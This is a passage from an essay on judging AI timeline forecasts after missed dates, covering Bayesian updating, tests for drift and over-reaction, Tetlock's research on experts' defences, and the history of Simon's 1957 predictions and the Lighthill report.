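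In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) uses a general form of this calculation to argue that resisting contrary evidence can be rational. People who protect a well-supported theory by blaming a weaker assumption may be following Bayes' rule, without any wishful thinking. His main example is Uranus, whose orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit. Astronomers found that planet, Neptune, the following year.

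Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. He died convinced that Vulcan existed. It doesn't, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it. Le Verrier's reasoning was similar both times, but astronomers could check it by looking for the planets, and they found only one.

Forecasters' explanations can be checked in the same way. The 78% figure applies only to someone who does not know whether funding held steady. If records show that funding failed, confidence in the theory returns to 90%, because the forecast never got a fair test. If funding held steady, the theory is refuted, at least on the strict terms of this example. A researcher who blames a funding cut without showing that one occurred has not justified returning to 90%.

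The researcher must also use the probability they gave the assumption before the miss. If they had been 95% sure of steady funding, they should have given the milestone a probability of about 86%, and a miss should cut their confidence in the theory from 90% to 31%. Forecasters who sounded certain beforehand can't later claim they knew the funding was doubtful. This is another reason to find the forecast's original wording, which may show whether the forecaster mentioned the assumption.

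Repeated misses should keep lowering confidence in a theory. Suppose the researcher makes two more forecasts from the same theory, each with a new assumption that deserves 60% confidence, and both fail. Confidence in the theory drops from 78% to 59% and then to 37%. A researcher who blames a new assumption each time and returns to 90% is making excuses, even if each explanation sounds reasonable by itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock catalogued the kinds of defences like this that experts use.

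The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom Gershman cites, described auxiliary assumptions as a "protective belt" around a theory's core. He thought scientists make progress when their revised theories yield new predictions and some of these come true. By that standard, a forecaster who blames a missed date on lost funding should predict what will happen once the money returns.

Gershman says it is unresolved whether people really are this rational, and he accepts that wishful thinking could explain many of the same observations. To settle the question for a particular forecaster, an observer would need to know what probabilities the forecaster held before the miss, and few forecasters write these down.

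### When drift is a fault

A rational forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Someone who is at 50% today and expects to be at 40% next year already has a reason to say 40%.

This rule holds even for forecasts of events that have not happened, though they can seem to break it. The forecaster who spread the milestone's probability evenly over twenty years gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the first ten. After one empty year, that chance is nine in nineteen, or about 47%, and it keeps falling with each empty year. But the forecaster also started with a 5% chance that the milestone would arrive in the first year, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The average of the two possible probabilities, weighted by their chances, is exactly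 50%. People who look only at milestones that never arrived see the steady decline and miss the jumps that balance it.

Median dates drift later for a similar reason. Each year that passes without the milestone removes the earliest part of the forecaster's distribution, so the median of what remains is later. A slip rate above zero is therefore not a fault in itself, and even a rate of 2 may not be. I. J. Good's date slipped sixteen years in eight, the same rate as the third forecaster's. Whether Good was consistent depends on how unsure he was when he first gave the date.

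Anyone judging a forecaster's update should compare how much later the predicted date has become with how much later the forecaster's own distribution implies it should be. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a median thirty years away, with only a 2% chance in the first ten years and about 2% for each year around the median. Ten years without AGI should then make the median date only about six months later, since the forecaster already thought AGI was unlikely in that period. If the median date has become ten years later, nearly all of that change needs another explanation, such as disappointing research results.

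A move to an earlier median always needs another explanation, because empty years alone can't make a median earlier. Kokotajlo's medians between 2018 and 2022, as listed by AI Futures Project, had a slip rate of roughly −10, so he must have been responding to new evidence or changing his mind about the old evidence.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 post that tracks named forecasters, shows most of them moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Its author notes that forecasters who follow Bayes' rule shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move next. The changes of direction are evidence against a steady drift, and forecasters who read the same news will naturally move together. But the post combines different definitions of AGI and rounds the forecasts to four dates, so it is too rough to properly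 test whether forecasters follow the rule.

Researchers can test for predictable changes in belief without knowing the right answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to language models by comparing a model's confidence at the start of its written reasoning with its confidence at the end. If the initial leaning predicts the direction of the change, the model is entrenching its first opinion instead of weighing the evidence.

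### Detecting over-reaction

A forecaster can also swing back and forth too much without drifting in either direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by multiplying the probability by one minus itself, which gives 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A rational forecaster's total movement equals, on average, the reduction in their uncertainty, because they should change their mind only as much as they learn.

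Their simplest example is a person waiting to see whether two coin tosses both come up heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is a tail, the probability drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it is a head, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

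Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 goes from 50% to 80%, 40%, 75% and 35% as news comes in, then to 0% when the year ends without it. The movement adds up to about 0.66, against an initial uncertainty of 0.25. This suggests that the forecaster treated each new model or disappointing release as more informative than it was, but doesn't prove it, since rational forecasters will sometimes meet an unusually misleading run of news. For a single question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of movement above 2.07, and they believe the true threshold is nearer 1.31. Because 0.66 is well below both figures, it would take many questions to show convincingly that this forecaster overreacts.

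Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. Those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second, so over-reaction seems to be a lasting habit in some people. In the betting market Betfair, the excess was under 5%, and about 1% without the smallest trades.

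The movement test is poor at catching a steady drift in one direction, which limits its use for AI forecasts. In simulations with 100 series of forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin gave an otherwise rational forecaster a starting probability of 60% when 50% was correct. A simple test for drift detected the error 52% of the time, while the movement test detected it only 6% of the time. The simple test is therefore the better choice for someone who suspects that forecasters keep putting off a date.

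Second, the movement test needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person could produce any series of changes in an expected value if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Published AGI dates have the same problem, because a median that jumps by ten years may reflect either over-reaction or a small change in a very wide distribution. Readers can't tell which from the dates alone, but they can if the forecaster also publishes a probability for a fixed year and keeps updating it.

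## Recognising the defences experts use after a miss

After a miss, forecasters usually offer an argument without the probabilities needed to calculate how far they should change their minds. Philip Tetlock began studying such arguments among specialists in world politics in the 1980s. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither American liberals nor conservatives foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Liberals feared that Ronald Reagan would drive the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Afterwards, almost everyone felt they had somehow been right. Conservatives said Reagan had forced the change, while liberals said a crumbling economy would have forced it anyway.

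Tetlock uses the term "belief-system defences" for arguments that protect a forecaster's general view after a forecast fails. The experts he studied forecast politics, so his results suggest what to look for in AI forecasting but don't show how common these defences are there.

### What the experts said after their dates passed

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock reported on specialists who had made five-year forecasts, including whether Soviet communism would survive, whether the white minority would still govern South Africa, and whether Quebec would leave Canada. When the five years were up, he interviewed them again and asked how they explained the results.

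Experts whose forecasts had failed were more likely than accurate ones to say that conditions had changed or that only the timing was off, or to dismiss forecasting itself. Yet they were almost as confident as the accurate experts in their own understanding of politics.

Both groups saw the same events. If those events showed that politics is too unpredictable to forecast, the accurate experts should have concluded this too, since they might just have been lucky. The most telling difference is therefore that the inaccurate experts were more willing to dismiss forecasting. Their appeal to changed conditions is easier to excuse. Forecasts are more likely to fail when the conditions they depend on change, so the inaccurate experts may have had more changes to report.

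Tetlock also asked experts about events that nearly happened. The hard-liners' coup of August 1991 might have saved Soviet communism if the plotters had been more resolute. South Africa might have become more repressive without F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Quebec might have left Canada if fewer than one voter in a hundred had switched sides in the 1995 referendum. Experts found these scenarios more plausible when the scenarios made a failed forecast look nearly right. In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a similar result from Tetlock's next paper, in which mistaken experts often said they had been almost right but accurate ones very rarely admitted they had been almost wrong.

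Experts with a high need for closure, meaning a preference for definite answers and simple explanations, were the most willing to accept close calls that rescued a forecast. In a separate study in the same 1998 paper, such experts were also especially likely to reject close calls that threatened their preferred theories of history.

Tetlock had at most a few dozen specialists per country, and splitting them by accuracy and need for closure left even fewer in each group. The results are therefore better evidence that inaccurate experts generally favour these defences than that their use varies with the country an expert studies.

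The similar levels of confidence are also hard to interpret on their own, since one miss need not do much to weaken an already strong belief. To show that the experts had changed their minds too little, Tetlock needed to know how much they should have changed them.

### How far they should have moved

In the next paper, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999, republished as a book chapter in 2002), Tetlock examined whether the defences worked and whether they were rational. They seem to have worked, since by Caplan's account experts with more reason to be surprised kept nearly as much confidence in their understanding of politics as those with less. Experts who had been at least 80% certain of a forecast were right only 45% of the time.

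Tetlock also asked experts how they would react if researchers announced new historical evidence, and randomly varied which side the evidence favoured. The experts looked hard for flaws only when the evidence contradicted their views. This is stronger evidence of bias than the interviews, because the experts who received unwelcome evidence were chosen at random.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). For some questions, Tetlock had experts state before the outcome how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely each outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident they should be in their view after the result.

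For example, an expert might be 80% confident in a view and give an outcome a 20% chance if that view is right and a 70% chance if the rival view is right. If the outcome occurs, the odds in favour of the expert's view should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.14 to 1, which lowers the expert's confidence to 53%.

Tetlock found that the experts' style of thinking affected how far they moved. He called those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs", and those who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories "foxes". *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, reports that surprised foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. In the example, a typical fox would end at about 64% and a typical hedgehog at 75%. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way, becoming more confident in a view that had just done badly.

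In this comparison, Tetlock judged the experts against the probabilities they had stated themselves, which avoids the usual dispute over what a miss should prove. Some experts who changed their views too little by that standard may still have been rational, because they had since learned something that really did excuse the miss. But it is hard to see why valid excuses would be so much more common among hedgehogs.

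Many experts also recalled giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. Someone who does this may sincerely believe they have no miss to explain, so a judge should check the written record before asking a forecaster what they predicted.

Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get their cooperation, so their public reputations were not at stake. This suggests that the defences were partly for their own benefit.

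### Seven defences and how to check them

Tetlock warned that some defences may be correct. For example, the Soviet coup plotters of 1991 may have come close to succeeding. A forecaster's need for an argument is no reason to accept or reject it. The table restates the seven defences in Tetlock's 2005 book, with invented examples about AI.

| Defence | The claim | What an AI forecaster might say |
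|---|---|---|
| Unmet conditions | The forecast depended on something that did not hold | "I assumed that spending on chips would keep doubling." |
| Outside shock | An unforeseeable event got in the way | "The war cut off our supply of chips." |
| Close call | The event almost happened | "The system missed the pass mark by one point." |
| Off on timing | The event is still coming, and only the date was wrong | "AGI will just take two years longer." |
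| Unpredictability | Nobody can forecast such things | "You can't put a date on a breakthrough." |
| Right mistake | The error was the safer one to make | "Better to warn people too early than too late." |
| Bad luck | The forecast was sound, but something unlikely happened | "I gave it 80%, and we got the other 20%." |

Blaming a miss on **unmet conditions** is fair if the original forecast named the condition, or clearly relied on it, and the condition then failed. A judge can check this by comparing the forecast with records such as spending figures. The failure must also be large enough to explain the miss. If a forecaster assumed that spending would rise by 100% a year and it rose by 95%, the shortfall probably can't explain a five-year delay.

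Experts may blame a miss on an outside shock, such as a war or pandemic. The original forecast need not have mentioned the shock, since forecasters can't list every possible one. But for the defence to hold, the shock must have come early enough, and done enough damage, to cause the delay. The best check is to look at similar projects that escaped it. If a chip shortage in one country supposedly prevented a milestone, laboratories with plenty of chips elsewhere should have reached it. Forecasters should also allow for shocks in general, so this defence does little to excuse someone who was 99% sure.

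**Close call.** If a forecast nearly came true, evidence from before the deadline should show it, such as a series of test scores approaching the pass mark. The judge should also check that the remaining gap was easy to close, because the last few points on a test can be the hardest to gain. Even a real close call may not justify the forecast. If one forecaster gave the milestone a 90% chance and another gave it 50%, evidence that the outcome could easily have gone either way supports the second forecaster. The judge can also check whether the first forecaster has ever described one of their own successes as lucky.

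One defence is that the forecast was only **off on timing**. Someone can have good reasons to expect an event but poor information about when it will happen, in which case the original forecast should have covered a wide range of dates. The judge can also look for intermediate steps. If the forecaster expected AI to automate programming before it automated research, and programming is now largely automated, the theory has some support even though the final date was wrong. The forecaster should give a new date and say what would count against the new forecast, because a claim that the event is "still coming" can't be proved wrong without a date.

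The **unpredictability defence** is that nobody can say when a breakthrough will come. It is fair if the forecaster said beforehand that they were very unsure. It is also fair if they have changed their mind and lower their confidence in their other forecasts too. A judge can check both by looking at the probability they gave before the miss and at what they predict next. A forecaster who gave 90% was claiming to know, and one who uses this defence but names a new year three months later hasn't really changed their mind.

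Some forecasters defend a miss as the **right mistake**, because warning too early can be better than warning too late. That is a reason to prepare, not to raise the probability. If preparing would prevent losses a hundred times greater than the money spent on it, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% can say so and still recommend preparing. The judge should check whether the original forecast separated the estimate from the recommendation, and whether the forecaster has accounted for the harm a false alarm does, including lost trust.

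A forecaster who blames a miss on **bad luck** can be checked against their whole record. If someone makes ten unrelated forecasts at 90% each and the probabilities are right, the chance of four or more misses is about 1.3%. A forecaster with that many misses is almost certainly overconfident.

Forecasters often use several defences together, and some combinations conflict. For instance, a forecaster who says that AGI almost arrived is claiming to know how close it was, which conflicts with also saying that nobody can predict AGI.

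### What makes the defences harder to use

Several practices make it harder to explain a miss away. Most research on them measures accuracy rather than how often forecasters make excuses, so it is only indirect evidence that the practices make forecasters more willing to admit mistakes.

#### Scores and tournaments

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number, which no later explanation can change. The usual choice is the Brier score. In one common version for yes-or-no questions, the judge squares the probability that the forecaster gave to the wrong answer and doubles the result, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

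The scoring rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% would give a better score if the event happened, but the expected score would worsen to 0.50 because the rule penalises confident misses so heavily. Pundits often face the opposite incentive, since a bold forecast attracts attention and they can explain it away if it fails.

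Forecasting tournaments apply such scores to many people answering the same questions. In the tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, Tetlock and colleagues found that training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by about 10%, as did working in teams or prediction markets rather than alone. The forecasters had little overconfidence, about as much as weather forecasters, who are known for good judgement.

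Tetlock and colleagues argue that repeated public losses in a tournament put pressure on people to reassess their views, because they have fewer ways to hide a failure. This is plausible, but they present it as an expectation, not a finding. Their forecasters were also mostly volunteers answering questions on many subjects, with much less to defend than a researcher who has spent twenty years on one theory of intelligence.

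#### Answering for reasons or for results

Asking forecasters to justify themselves can help or backfire, depending on when they have to do it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, such as capital punishment. Participants either expected to defend their views to another participant or believed their answers were confidential, and they wrote down their thoughts either before or after taking a position. Coders rated how well the thoughts recognised and connected different sides of the issue, on a scale from 1 to 7.

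Among people who had not yet taken a position, those who expected to face someone whose opinions they didn't know scored 2.05, against 1.56 for those who answered confidentially. They seemed to be anticipating objections. Among people who had already taken a position, the same expectation lowered the score from 1.64 to 1.39, as they concentrated on reasons they were right. People who had not yet taken a position but knew the other person's politics tended to move towards that person's views.

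A forecaster who has missed a date has already committed to a prediction, so demanding an explanation then may just produce a better defence. It would be more useful to ask for the reasoning when the forecaster gives the date, and to have readers with different views question it. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects how people make decisions, but not always for the better.

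*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared accountability for reasoning with accountability for results over a ten-month tournament. The researchers judged one group of forecasters only on accuracy, a second on their methods and written explanations, and a third on both. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the Brier scores were 0.28, 0.33 and 0.30 respectively (lower is better). The advantage of judging people on accuracy grew over time, although those judged on their reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge with others.

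A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41. That comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited this group differently and didn't train it. Training probably doesn't explain the difference, though, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy did about as well as trained ones in a side comparison.

No one can score an AGI forecast for accuracy until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. Until then, forecasters can get feedback on their accuracy by making forecasts about the next year or two, and they can publish the reasoning behind their longer forecasts so that other people can learn from it.

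#### Frequent, small updates

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 people in the same series of tournaments changed their forecasts on 481 questions. They grouped the forecasters by how often they updated and how large their changes were, then measured accuracy on a different set of questions so that a few lucky answers could not affect both the grouping and the accuracy scores.

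| How forecasters updated | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Often, in small steps | 0.292 |
| Often, in large steps | 0.374 |
| Rarely, in small steps | 0.394 |
| Rarely, in large steps | 0.432 |

Forecasters typically changed a forecast by about 20 percentage points. "Superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, changed theirs by only 11 points on average but made about five forecasts per question, compared with two for other forecasters. Those who often re-entered the same number tended to be less accurate, so returning to a question does not help much if the forecaster only confirms the old answer.

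Small updates were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good, because a forecaster who starts near the right answer has less to correct. Advising everyone to make smaller updates would therefore be a mistake. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with smaller updates, accuracy fell by up to 4%. About 65% of forecasters would have made more accurate final forecasts with larger updates. How often forecasters updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecast but strongly related to the accuracy of their last.

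Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training, which included advice on using historical frequencies and combining sources. The training improved accuracy by 8–10%. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller changes to their forecasts, although the training did not include advice to prefer small changes. These smaller changes accounted for an estimated 29% of the improvement, with a wide uncertainty range of 9% to 55%.

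These findings support publishing regular updates on AI dates, with reasons for each change, but they are less useful for judging an individual forecaster. Half of the tournament questions lasted less than three months, and Atanasov and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common. A surprising new AI system can justify a large change at once. Someone who moves a date by one month every month may look careful without ever admitting that the original forecast was wrong.

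#### Written criteria and advance bets

Vague wording makes many defences unnecessary. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, so a forecaster who uses it can claim success whatever the outcome. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock call for questions that pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer them without asking what they mean. "Will AI transform science by 2030?" fails this test, but a question that names a prize, a judging panel and a closing date could pass.

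Written criteria settle whether the event happened, but not what a miss implies for the theory behind the forecast. For that, Tetlock and colleagues recommend "reputational bets", in which people with opposing theories agree before the result how much each outcome should change their confidence. The expert in the earlier example would write down in advance that their confidence will fall from 80% to 53% if the unwelcome outcome occurs. They could still blame an outside shock afterwards, but would have to explain why it justifies breaking the agreement. Forecasters can make this easier by listing the excuses they would accept, such as a war that stops chip production.

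Betting money may also make people more careful. Caplan describes a 2005 experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini in which people took a vocabulary test, then voted on whether to award a prize for scoring in the top half or give everyone a 50% chance of winning. With real money at stake, people were overconfident about an easy, familiar test but underconfident about an unfamiliar one. The effect was weak when they only imagined the money. Caplan concludes, with 75% confidence, that Tetlock's experts would have moderated their forecasts if they had been betting.

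The experiment tested people's opinions of their own vocabulary, so it is weak evidence about experts defending a theory. Money can also make experts less overconfident without making them more accurate, and the volunteers in the experiment became too modest. For AI dates, the main benefit of a bet may be that both sides must first agree on what counts as winning.

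## The promises of the 1960s, the Lighthill report and the funding cuts

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh and, on behalf of himself and Allen Newell, made four predictions for the next ten years. By the mid-1970s the American and British governments had cut their support for several kinds of AI research. The usual account is that researchers lost their funding because they had promised too much and missed their dates.

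### Simon's four predictions

Simon based his predictions on existing programs. In passages that Conversable Economist reprints, he described one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that proved theorems, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. He warned that such successes were "still very few", but he gave no probabilities or range of dates.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Time taken, compared with ten years |
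|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 4 times as long |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a strict one | 3.9 or 6.9 times as long |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date | Impossible to calculate |
| Most theories in psychology are computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | Unmet | No end date |

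The date when the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Specialists cared about the result, but most mathematicians could ignore it. Someone who wants a result that the whole profession would call important might wait until AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, which Todd dates to September 2026.

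The music prediction is even harder to grade because Simon didn't specify how many critics had to agree. He said in the same speech that "a competent judge" already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting. If one such judge is enough, the prediction had almost come true when he made it, but if it requires broad agreement among critics, nobody can identify the year it was fulfilled.

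The psychology prediction reflected Simon's unusual view of theories. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain that he considered a program simulating human thought to be a psychological theory in itself, with the same standing as a set of equations in physics. Many psychologists adopted computer models, but "most theories" never took the form of programs. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, Gobet (2001) recalls Simon's disappointment in his last years that his approach was losing ground, first to neural network models and then to neuroscience.

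Simon was pleased with the chess result. According to Gobet, he called the error factor rather small, and *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, also records that he put it at four. Expressing the error as a factor makes it sound smaller than it was. Simon had predicted ten years and Deep Blue's win took forty, so a research budget planned around 1967 would have been thirty years early.

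Simon also had a theory of how a machine would win. He expected it to use heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb to pick out a few promising moves, much as people do. Gobet says Simon was disappointed that Deep Blue won by brute force instead. Simon and Seirawan (1997) judged the theory more favourably in *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. They mentioned the IBM team's claim to have improved the machine's chess knowledge, and estimated that it effectively considered only four or five moves in each position. However, part of that reduction came from a standard technique for skipping moves that cannot affect the result, which requires no understanding of chess. Deep Blue's win is therefore good evidence for Simon's prediction that a machine would win, but weak evidence for his theory of how it would do so.

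Simon never withdrew the predictions. In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again in the equivalent position, for the same reasons. He added, "Some people never seem to learn." His assessment was generous, since all four predictions had failed by their deadline.

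### How many researchers shared the optimism

Within months, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected to the predictions in a 1958 letter to the journal that had published them. The letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, sarcastically advises would-be prophets to "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised his complaint as saying they had been incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each point.

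Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop, but in 1961 he suggested that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further in his 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser, who expected to find the report poor, concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers had hardly responded to them. Readers at the time would have had trouble recognising this because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, the Dartmouth organisers should by every reasonable measure have been more reliable than an outsider like Dreyfus.

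In the earliest known survey of expert opinion, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Donald Michie, who led AI research at the University of Edinburgh, reported their answers.

| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
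| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Nearly three-quarters expected to wait more than twenty years. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. No such system existed in 2022, so every answer has failed except the most pessimistic one, which was also the most popular.

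The survey is limited evidence about the 1960s because the respondents had already seen fifteen years of slow progress, and some might have given much earlier dates in 1960. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. But other evidence also suggests that the famous dates came from an outspoken minority. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level AI, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

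### The ALPAC report on machine translation

The first big cut came in 1966, a year before Simon's deadline. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed machine translation for the US National Academy of Sciences, found that no one had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and saw no immediate prospect of one. According to a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

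The committee found the results poor by judging what the machines could do, so it did not need a predicted date to have passed. Its own forecast covered only the immediate future and was right for that period. By 1990 the European Commission was using a system called Systran to draft translations of official documents, which people then corrected. The drafts were good enough to be useful, although Systran once translated "satellite channel" into French as if it referred to the English Channel.

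### What Lighthill concluded

Britain's Science Research Council funded most university research in science and was receiving more and more applications from AI researchers. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who agreed to review the field as an outsider. Lighthill spent about two months reading and consulting researchers, and claimed expenses for 39 full days.

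Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation**, aimed to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or working out the structure of chemicals.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system**, used programs to test theories about the brain and the mind.
- **B, the bridge**, was mainly the building of robots. Lighthill included any program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, such as one that stacks imaginary blocks.

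Lighthill saw respectable progress in automation and brain studies, though less than researchers had hoped. He thought robot building had largely failed, and since it was supposed to connect the other two, he doubted that AI was a single field.

Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a program considers more items. Suppose a program must find the right set of facts for solving a problem. Ten facts can form 1,024 sets, twenty about a million, and forty about a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more facts in the same time, so faster machines would not be enough to make a general-purpose program work. Lighthill argued that programs succeeded only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, and that much of the intelligence was then human. The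 best chess programs, for example, relied on people's rules for evaluating a position and still played only as well as a decent English club player.

Lighthill also considered the strongest recent evidence against his view. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could hold a conversation about blocks on a table, and it had made some researchers optimistic again. Lighthill praised it at length, but noted that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to handle such a tiny subject. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to much wider subjects.

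Forecasts were part of Lighthill's case. He wrote that published claims had gone even further than most researchers expected, and had embarrassed those researchers when the claims failed. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, or that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such predictions with the results of earlier ones.

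Lighthill forecast that over the next 25 years automation and brain research would advance by moving closer to engineering and biology, robot building would lose prestige and then money, and AI would break up as a field. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990), a former civil servant, checked some of his judgements. Lam found that Lighthill had been right about reading print and, so far, about the difficulty of recognising speech, but too pessimistic about translation. Lighthill had also failed to foresee the revival of neural networks. Overall, Lam thought Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. Lighthill himself had told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed very much as he forecast. But his advice affected which research received money, so he was partly responsible for the outcomes he had forecast.

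### The replies and the televised debate

The council published the report in 1973 with comments from four other scientists, who disagreed with one another (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). The computer scientist Roger Needham basically accepted Lighthill's conclusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who used computers to study the mind, objected mainly that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. Michie rejected the report and was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty.

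That year Lighthill also debated Michie, John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC televised it. McCarthy argued that slow progress was no reason to abandon a science. He recalls in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990) that he pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy was disappointed that the BBC cut this exchange, because he thought it showed how readily Lighthill would give up on a science. He was writing from memory and gave the wrong year for the debate, so his wording of the exchange may not be exact.

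McCarthy's written reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), is more careful. He argued that Lighthill's categories had no place for the field's main purpose, studying how any problem-solver, human or machine, can represent and use information. Someone who leaves this out will naturally see no purpose in the work. He also denied that the combinatorial explosion had surprised anyone, since AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and used the word "heuristic" for a device that reduces it.

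However, McCarthy conceded part of the criticism about predictions. Some researchers had invented general problem-solving schemes, such as the General Problem Solver by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, and had published dates based on them. If the schemes had been as good as their inventors believed, he wrote, the goals might have been achieved, "but regrettably they were mistaken". He asked inventors of future schemes to express their hopes more cautiously. This is a good way to explain a missed forecast, because McCarthy blamed the theory behind it instead of funding or bad luck. It was also easier for him to write because the forecasts he mentioned were other people's.

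McCarthy's own record was less cautious. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy had also bet £250 that chess programs would improve considerably by 1978. In the 1974 review he said that he would be disappointed to lose, though not extremely surprised, and that he saw no way to set a date for master-level chess. He lost the bet in 1978, when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program.

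### The cuts in Britain and the United States

Lighthill's report contained no detailed spending recommendations, and the published version left out his comments on individual British projects. It still became the basis for ending support at all but two universities. Lam, who had sat on a similar government committee, suggests that one strong view could decide the matter because members often had no firm opinion and were grateful to anyone who did. He thinks the report's reputation did more damage than its text, especially among the great majority who had not read it. British funding recovered only in the early 1980s, after Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers and Britain responded with its own Alvey programme.

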